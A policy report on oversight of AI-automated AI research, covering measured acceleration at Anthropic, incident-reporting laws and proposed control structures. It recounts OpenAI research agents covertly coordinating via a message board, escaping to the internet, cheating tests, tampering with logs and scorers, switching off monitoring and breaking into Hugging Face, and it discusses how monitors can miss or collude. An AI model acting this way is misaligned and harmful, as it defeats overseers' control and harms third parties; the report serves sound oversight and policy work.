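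*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times faster makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, and finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Better algorithms also account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

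In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the rate of AI progress to the research labour behind it. In the model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If software supplies half of the growth and training compute grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (3 × ½ + ½ = 2), or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two-thirds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic and did not see the redacted evidence.

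Software improvements require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour. On that assumption, making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

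The two figures are close, but the calculated one depends heavily on how much labour contributes to research. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the same gain in software would take eight to 27 times as much labour.

The share of research work that is automated is least informative when automation is nearly complete. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would run at ten times its original speed. If AI then took over half of the remaining work, the share would rise only to 95%, but research would run at twenty times its original speed. An overseer who tracked only the share could miss this doubling.

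### How fast the models are improving

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

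METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

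METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic researchers told METR of "signs of life". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

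Even the company doing the research has difficulty separating AI's contribution from people's. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview model improved much faster than the trend, Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic would not share the details. METR's 80% figure is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted the grounds for it.

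The evidence of acceleration from outside Anthropic is weaker. According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. METR more recently found acceleration when it included models from every developer, but its estimate was 1.4 rather than 1.9. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

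The disagreement is partly about which models to count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looks only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The choice of curve also matters. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by comparing several curves, including a straight line, a line with one break and an exponential, but these can be hard to tell apart with only a few months of data after a change.

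The public evidence therefore supports an acceleration at Anthropic more strongly than it supports a doubling of pace there. It also supports a smaller acceleration across the industry. The evidence gives overseers a reason to measure the gap between internal and public models directly. If the example developer's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, and research is moving at twice its old pace, the public is missing progress that would once have taken six months.

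Most benchmarks test engineering and leave out judgement about which experiments to run. In an early experiment on that judgement, Wen and colleagues (2025) had AI systems predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues report that the systems beat human experts in some cases. But picking the better of two ideas is a much narrower task than deciding what to study.

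### How much human review remains

A fast pace is more worrying if nobody checks the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They are most concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the research needs and what it gets. Automation can widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check and people become less familiar with the details. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept.

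A simple calculation shows roughly how much of the agents' work people could check. Suppose the example developer's 20,000 agents each make five changes to its code a day, for a total of 100,000. If its 1,000 researchers each spend two hours a day on review, at ten minutes a change, they can check 12,000 changes, or 12%. That share falls to 6% if the agents double their output. Time records would show whether researchers do two hours of review a day, but not how carefully they read.

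Other AI systems would have to check the remaining 88,000 changes, so the overseer also needs to know how well they do it. In a staged test, the company instructs an AI to sabotage an experiment or plant a hidden weakness in a copy of its research environment, then records how often its oversight systems catch the attempt. A retrospective study examines a random sample of real work to find which defects got through, how serious they were and how long they went unnoticed. Comparing defect rates in work that people did and did not review would give some idea of what human review contributes, provided the two kinds of work were similar.

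Incident counts need more careful interpretation. A rise in recorded attempts to subvert research may mean that the models are behaving worse or that the company has become better at catching them. A low count is more dangerous to misread, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Staged tests help here too. If oversight systems catch only half of the planted sabotage, a month without recorded incidents is not very reassuring.

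Permission lists are easier to collect. They show whether an agent may change production code, start a training run or open sensitive files without a person's approval. Records of who approved what are still needed, because a company can require approval for every large training run while its staff approve each one in seconds.

### How the figures go wrong

Staff surveys are cheap, and some questions are hard to study otherwise, but people are bad at estimating how much a tool speeds them up. Introducing its own survey in May, METR (2026) calls the difficulty of answering complex quantitative questions the method's most severe problem. In another review that month, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on in its February risk report. It said the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, so the results provided little evidence about the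 overall level of risk. Having a model rate the work avoids these problems but introduces others. It would be a modest improvement if outside experts rated a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's scores, and the company published how often their ratings agreed with the model's.

Benchmarks become less informative as models approach the top score. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few very long tasks to distinguish a good model from a much better one. According to METR, Anthropic's own benchmarks are also nearing their limits. When scores are close to the maximum, they can fail to show that progress is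 accelerating. Scores can also give a false impression of acceleration if a test's answers have leaked into the training data.

Companies also choose what to disclose. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's own safety threshold is a doubling of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. From one indicator in that version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic also judged in the private version that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not have known how close the company was to its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in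 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR's own assessment has a similar limitation, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is serious, since publishing a research method to prove that research is moving quickly could speed it up further. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The public still has to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It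 also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

Once a high figure brings legal duties, companies have a reason to understate it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that a company might do so for fear of government intervention. Where there are no such duties, companies may be tempted to exaggerate, because a high figure impresses customers and recruits. The share of code written by AI would be especially easy to manipulate. A company that wanted a lower number could have engineers make small edits to AI-written code and count it as their own. A minimum number of hours spent on review would be almost as easy to game, since staff could leave the work open on their screens without reading it.

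Records that a company needs for its own purposes are harder to distort. Developers track computing power closely because they pay for it and reserve it months ahead, and they keep accounts of research spending for tax purposes. An overseer could compare these records with the company's reported automation. If the example developer claimed that agents did little of its research while the computing power that ran them tripled, it would have to explain the discrepancy. It could still mislabel the work, so an outsider would have to examine a sample of the computing jobs. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the exercise midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

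## Requiring reports, incident notices and protection for whistleblowers

METR could examine Anthropic's internal figures only because Anthropic allowed it to. When Anthropic dropped the check on how it divides its computing power, METR had no right to continue it. A legal reporting duty would not depend on a company's consent. Legislators who write one have to decide what companies must report, who receives the reports, how often they are due, and how soon companies must give notice of an incident.

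Outside researchers can check a public report, but a company will disclose as little as it can because its rivals read the report too. A regulator can receive trade secrets in confidence, though the public then has to trust the regulator to understand them. An auditor can compare a report with the company's own records, but this takes time and access. Quarterly reports show trends but can arrive late, since the example developer could train dozens of small research models between reports. Incident notices arrive sooner, but a company rarely understands an incident in its first few days.

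The US government briefly collected such information. According to IFP, it used the Defense Production Act in January 2024 to gather information privately about frontier AI development, and that September it proposed a rule requiring regular reports. It never finalised the rule, and the states have since filled part of the gap.

### What existing law requires for internal models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, makes some duties public and others confidential. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that covers internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A report on a particular model is due only when the company makes that model available to others, so a model that stays in-house never needs one.

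Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A risk is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The law does not specify what an assessment must measure, so a company could comply without stating how much of its research is done by AI.

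An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators made concessions to opponents by removing internal risk assessments from the public disclosures, limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and dropping independent audits. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, about what the example developer spends on research in an hour and a half. The penalty applies only to *large* frontier developers, so a laboratory with little revenue must still report incidents, but the act sets no fine if it fails to.

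New York's RAISE Act requires similar risk summaries every three months. They go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office can also add reporting requirements by rule, so it could ask companies for figures on automated research without a new law.

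European Union law is less clear. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the European market. Under recital 97, in the Act's preamble, they should not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the training code for next year's product is arguably essential to that product, even if no customer uses the model. For models that the Act covers, companies that sign the code of practice agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for other harms.

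Chan and colleagues argue that current rules do not give governments enough information about automated research. In support, they cite two 2026 papers, Kwon and Casper's *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* and Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act*.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events to May, when the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 26 May one had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.

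On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team's repairs happened to erase the agents' messages, but the leaders of the response did not know the agents had been using a message board. OpenAI then resumed testing the models' hacking abilities.

By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board. Those stuck on difficult test problems began looking for answers on other companies' systems, and over several days from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. The company disclosed its part on 21 July.

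OpenAI's first statement (2026) did not mention the message board. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for the company to explain what had happened. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. It published its full account on 26 August, five weeks after the first disclosure.

Outside investigators published their findings the same day. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that within four hours they had a way to cheat on any problem in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the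 cheated answers, partly by trying to tamper with logs. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But OpenAI had defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warning signs in May and June.

### Which laws would have required a report?

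IFP claims that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. California's emergency services office took the same view of SB 53, the state's own law. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

The law's text is more open to dispute. The California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

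The agents tried to tamper with logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception of its own staff. The law also lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe. But the agents mostly got past technical barriers without deceiving anyone, and stealing test answers falls far short of causing a billion dollars of damage. The state's reading is reasonable, though a stricter regulator could have defended the opposite one.

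In any case, the public would not have learned much from a report. OpenAI would have had 15 days after discovering the incident to report it, or until 4 August if the count began on 20 July. By then the incident had been public for two weeks. The report would have been exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymised totals.

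IFP is right about both states. New York's RAISE Act could not have applied because it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If it had been in force, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the incident instead of California's 15 days. But the act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, so it would probably have been just as unclear whether the incident qualified.

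Europe's rules might have required a report. The main model was for internal use only, so OpenAI could have relied on recital 97. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not limited to internal use, also took part and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which calls for a report within five days when a model on the European market is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. That report would have gone to the AI Office, not to the public.

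The gap is wider for smaller models, because SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to report incidents involving models trained with 10^26 FLOP or less. If the example developer's 8 × 10^24 FLOP research model broke into another company, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in, even if people died.

### Reporting incidents before they cause harm

A law that requires reports only after serious harm also misses the most useful warnings. Suppose companies had to report within 72 hours whenever a model left the environment it was supposed to stay in. Counting from the security incident of 5 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 8 July, two days before the agents turned to Hugging Face. A regulator could hardly have acted in two days. A report on what the internal team saw in late May would have given the regulator about six weeks, but only if the team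 had recognised the importance of what it saw and passed it on.

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. A small office could read that many reports from each of a handful of companies, but the number would grow as companies ran more agents, and companies might object that a reporting rule would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR recommends companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. A law could similarly require a quick notice when a model reaches someone else's systems and a periodic summary of other incidents.

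The first notice should be short, and the law should require updates. OpenAI's account changed substantially between 21 July and 26 August, with no sign that the company meant to mislead. Under SB 53, a company "may" file an amended report when it learns more, so the state could receive only an incomplete first version.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They conclude that California still needs to ensure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

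### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

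The complaint contrasts the 80 or more incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators with the 27 it had disclosed publicly. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also points to OpenAI's finding in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

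These are allegations, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. But if the numbers are right, investigators with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from those practices, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of the 53 undisclosed incidents, the fines would total only $265,000, so the orders and the profits matter far more. The suit shows that a state can act without a law on AI incidents, but it does so after the event and through the courts, which is too slow to warn anyone about the next incident.

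### Reporting duties in the pending bills

IFP describes three federal bills that would cover models used only inside a company. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain publicly how they review risk assessments before deciding to use a model internally. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This would extend something like New York's system to the whole country, but how much the Act would add depends on how it defines an incident.

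The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would do more to reveal automated research. A company would have to report an internal model that had shown it could materially accelerate or automate AI research, even if nothing had gone wrong. However, the bill covers only models that show this ability "when unprompted". The example developer instructs its 20,000 agents to do research, so it could say that all of their work is prompted. Legislators could avoid this dispute by deleting "when unprompted".

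California's SB 27 would require the biggest developers to publish "frontier visibility reports" on what their models can do, how they divide their computing power, and how much their staff say AI speeds up their work. Lifland and colleagues expect the reports to contribute only a small part of the bill's effect, apart from their use in checking compliance with its limits on research. Independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after those limits take effect, and the regulator could not audit companies before then. Each developer could also choose how to count its computing operations, and would prefer the method that made its research share look smallest.

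| Law or bill | What the company reports | Who receives it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | Risks from internal use | California's emergency services office, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| SB 53 (law) | Critical safety incidents | The same office, in confidence | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent danger to life |
| RAISE Act (law from January 2027) | Risks from internal use | New York's financial services department, in confidence | Every three months |
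| RAISE Act (law from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | The same department, in confidence | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent danger to life |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | Risks from internal use | US Commerce Department, in confidence | Periodically |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | Critical safety incidents | Federal government | 72 hours |
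| SB 27 (bill) | Capabilities, staff surveys and division of compute | The public | Independent checks from October 2028 |

### Protecting employees who speak up

Reporting duties depend on the company recognising a problem and admitting it. Employees may know of problems that their managers have missed or concealed.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the violation or danger exists, and can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the matter. These provisions do not protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

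Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom the report accuses. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This helps the employee considerably, because a company can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal.

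The California Legislature wrote these protections to cover foundation models of any size, unlike the reporting duties. An employee of the example developer could therefore report a danger from the small research model even though the company has no duty to.

But few employees qualify, because the law covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If the example developer has 50 such people among its 1,000 research staff, the other 950 have only California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of violations of the law, so they would have no protection for reporting something dangerous but legal. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

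If an engineer at OpenAI had seen the agents' messages in May and alerted the state, SB 53 would have protected them only if their job involved safety incidents. Even a safety specialist would have struggled to show reasonable cause to believe that a few notes between agents posed a danger on the scale the law requires. The employees best placed to give an early warning would therefore have taken a legal risk by reporting what they saw.

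The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, which makes federal law more important. According to IFP, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protections for people who report security weaknesses in AI systems, violations of the law, or threats to national security or public health and safety. Security weaknesses are the most useful category, because an engineer can identify one without predicting a catastrophe.

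### How much should the public see?

IFP wants Congress to require companies to disclose publicly how they manage the risks of automated research. The disclosures would include documents that set out how a company intends its models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. IFP would also have companies report incidents to the government. It wants them to publish figures on how far they have automated their research, but does not recommend requiring this by law.

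IFP's own argument could support requiring companies to publish these figures. IFP thinks most frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the industry's general technical measurements, so publishing them would do little to help a rival. It notes that in 2020 OpenAI published detailed information about how it built GPT-3. It also thinks the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial sensitivity. If this is right, leaving publication voluntary is hard to justify, particularly since a company with worrying figures has the most reason to withhold them.

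Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors. These would include the share of research contributions that AI makes, the pace of algorithmic progress, and the split of research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. Companies would also report how they decide to widen internal use of a research model, where AI influences high-stakes research decisions, and what incidents have occurred. Because rivals would not see the reports, companies could include the details that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment.

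Confidential reporting has its own risks. An office that held research data from every frontier developer would attract spies. SB 53 limits access to staff with a specific need to know, but that doesn't secure an emergency services department against a foreign intelligence agency. Officials could also misread or ignore the data, and nobody outside could tell.

A law could set different disclosure rules for each figure, depending on how much it would reveal to competitors. They learn very little about Anthropic's methods from the fact that AI led 26% of the company's research in August. A breakdown of which algorithmic changes produced the biggest gains would help them far more, because it would show them which changes to try. Companies could publish the first kind of figure and give the second only to the government and an auditor. Incident reports could follow a similar rule. The public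 would learn promptly that a model had escaped its limits, but the technical details would stay confidential until the affected companies had repaired their systems.

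## Keeping people in charge of automated research inside the company

Incident reports reach a regulator only after an AI agent has acted. Rules could also require companies to control the research process, so that people decide in advance what agents may do and can stop them when something goes wrong. The main options are limits on each agent's permissions, tamper-evident logs, stricter checks for riskier actions, human approval for consequential changes, and a tested way to halt work. OpenAI has adopted some of these voluntarily, so it can also drop them.

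### What makes human approval meaningful

In March 2024, scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, object that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". Their paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. It doesn't define meaningful approval either, but it recommends four safeguards.

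Two safeguards should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. Staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains its models, tests them and concludes that they are safe. The company should also be able to detect agents that badly misuse its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs, and have a plan for restricting them or shutting them down.

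The other two should be ready before agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. The company should quickly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that its automated research creates or worsens, and it should be able to stop both people and AI systems from stealing its critical software. Clymer and colleagues mean agents that could take about a year, with little human help, to develop the ability to kill tens of millions of people. They accept that this may never happen.

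Clymer and colleagues consider a company to have automated most of its research if losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, the layoffs would halve it, so a company meets this threshold once AI more than doubles what its staff can do. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain, so Anthropic has met it unless the true gain is less than half of that. Clymer and colleagues meant their thresholds to aid discussion, not to serve as legal triggers. They also warned that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started when the paper appeared in April 2025 would still be preparing most of them now.

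The paper comes closest to a definition where it calls for understanding. Staff should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. By that standard, an engineer who approves a new training method after reading only an AI's summary has not meaningfully approved it. Current measures of human supervision do not test for understanding. Anthropic counts research as led by AI when a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can do all of this without understanding the work.

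### A gateway, two monitors and an outside panel

In a December 2026 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, Ginns and colleagues proposed a full structure for supervising automated research. The research model would work in a sealed computing environment and could affect the outside world only through a single gateway, which would be digital infrastructure and not an AI model. The gateway would allow only operations that people had approved in advance, record every action, and be able to stop the model at any moment. Because everything would pass through the gateway, the model could not propose one action and carry out another.

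The gateway also writes the log, so the record does not depend on the model's reports of its own actions. The log is tamper-evident, meaning that any later change can be detected. One common method adds to each entry a fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry makes all the later fingerprints wrong. A copy of the log would go to somebody outside the company.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this separation. It argues that a system able to modify itself can also rewrite any safeguard built into it, so the system must not be able to change the human veto or the machinery that enforces it. Even without this argument, the discovery that OpenAI's agents could switch off their own monitoring is reason enough to keep the controls out of their reach.

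Before each project, human researchers would sort the actions they expect into tiers of risk, and the checks would depend on the tier.

| Action | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Routine work | A monitoring model from the same provider checks every action first; a second monitor, from another provider, checks a sample |
| Work that is harder to reverse, such as changing the next model's training or the tests it must pass | Both monitors, plus people who have read a written case for the change |
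| Creating a successor or promoting it to wider use | A person, every time |
| Restarting work that a monitor has frozen | A person from the external review panel |

The first monitor comes from the same provider because only a model about as capable as the research model could check everything it does. It might share that model's blind spots, or even collude with it, so Ginns and colleagues add the second monitor, which reports to an independent external panel. The panel reports to a government body and can do so without asking the company's board. Either monitor can freeze a run on its own, but nobody inside the company can lift the freeze.

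Frequent false alarms would make the power to freeze work expensive. Suppose the example developer's 20,000 agents each make ten changes a day, twice the rate assumed earlier, for a total of 200,000. If the monitors wrongly froze work on one change in 10,000, the panel would have to clear 20 false alarms a day. It would need technical staff on call at all hours, and the company would press for less sensitive monitors.

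The second monitor also raises a commercial problem. If a rival supplies it as an online service, the rival's computers receive details of the developer's research. If it runs on the developer's own machines, the rival has to hand over its model weights. A model whose weights anyone can download avoids both problems, but would probably be less capable than the model it was checking. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that their design depends on a company accepting an outside monitor or the law requiring one. It seems unlikely that a company would accept one voluntarily.

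Human sign-off for successors is the simplest part to write into law, and it requires a person to approve every generation. The law would still have to define a successor. If the example developer trained a new small research model every six days, reviewers would have to judge each one before the next arrived. Developers also keep improving existing models. If each update counted as a successor, approvals would soon become routine, but if only new training runs counted, a model could change a great deal without human approval.

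### Where the structure acts too late

Ginns and colleagues tried their design on five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems have shown in experiments. The design stopped three of the incidents before they took effect, but not the other two.

The designers chose the five incidents and worked out on paper how their own structure would respond. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but the result of three out of five does not show how often a real monitor would notice a real problem. The two late cases mean that a company using the full structure would also need a way to repair damage.

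Faults in automated research can be difficult to repair. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that removing an unsafe component may leave behind skills, workflows or successor systems derived from it. If the example developer had trained a new research model every six days and found a fault six weeks after it entered the training code, seven models might have inherited it. The log would help staff trace them only if it recorded which model, data and code went into each successor.

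OpenAI reports that when a model works for hours or weeks, monitoring individual actions is no longer enough to track the aim of the whole run. A person asked to approve one step would therefore need to see what came before it, which would make each review longer.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose 1% of the example developer's 200,000 daily changes are important enough to need human review, and each review takes half an hour. Reviewing these 2,000 changes takes 1,000 hours, or a full working day for 125 people. That is an eighth of the research staff, which is expensive but possible. If 10% of the changes need review, the company needs 1,250 full-time reviewers, more than its research staff of 1,000.

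The rule for sorting changes into tiers therefore matters more than the requirement for human approval. If a law required approval of all "significant" changes without defining the term, the company could choose any number between these two and would have a strong reason to choose the lower one.

The example developer has more agents than real companies had in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August. At that ratio, and with the same ten changes per agent-workday, a company with 1,000 researchers would need 19 reviewers to check 1% of changes and 194 to check 10%. But agent use per researcher at OpenAI had grown elevenfold in five months. Another elevenfold rise would increase the number of reviewers needed to 213 for 1% and more than 2,100 for 10%.

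For now, people stay involved partly because the agents need their help. OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours included at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI also still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. As agents improve, they will need less correction, and a company that relied on these interventions to keep its staff informed would have to deliberately set up another way to do so.

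### Using AI to review AI

The obvious response to these figures is to let AI do most of the reviewing and send people only the difficult cases, as frontier companies already do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

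In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. By November it covered every internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That would include agents doing research.

OpenAI says monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, but it did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At the example developer, research takes 60% of all computing power. If running the agents accounts for a third of that, or 20% of the total, monitoring them would take another 4% of the total, nearly as much as the 5% that the developer devotes to safety work. The developer could afford this, and it would be far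 cheaper than hiring 1,250 reviewers.

The harder problem is the flaws the AI reviewer misses. Suppose people see 1% of the changes and AI alone checks the other 198,000 each day. If one in 10,000 of those has a serious flaw, there are about 20 serious flaws a day, and a reviewer that catches 95% of them misses about one. Adding a second reviewer with the same success rate would cut this to about one every 20 days if the two make their mistakes independently, because both would then miss the same flaw only once in 400 times.

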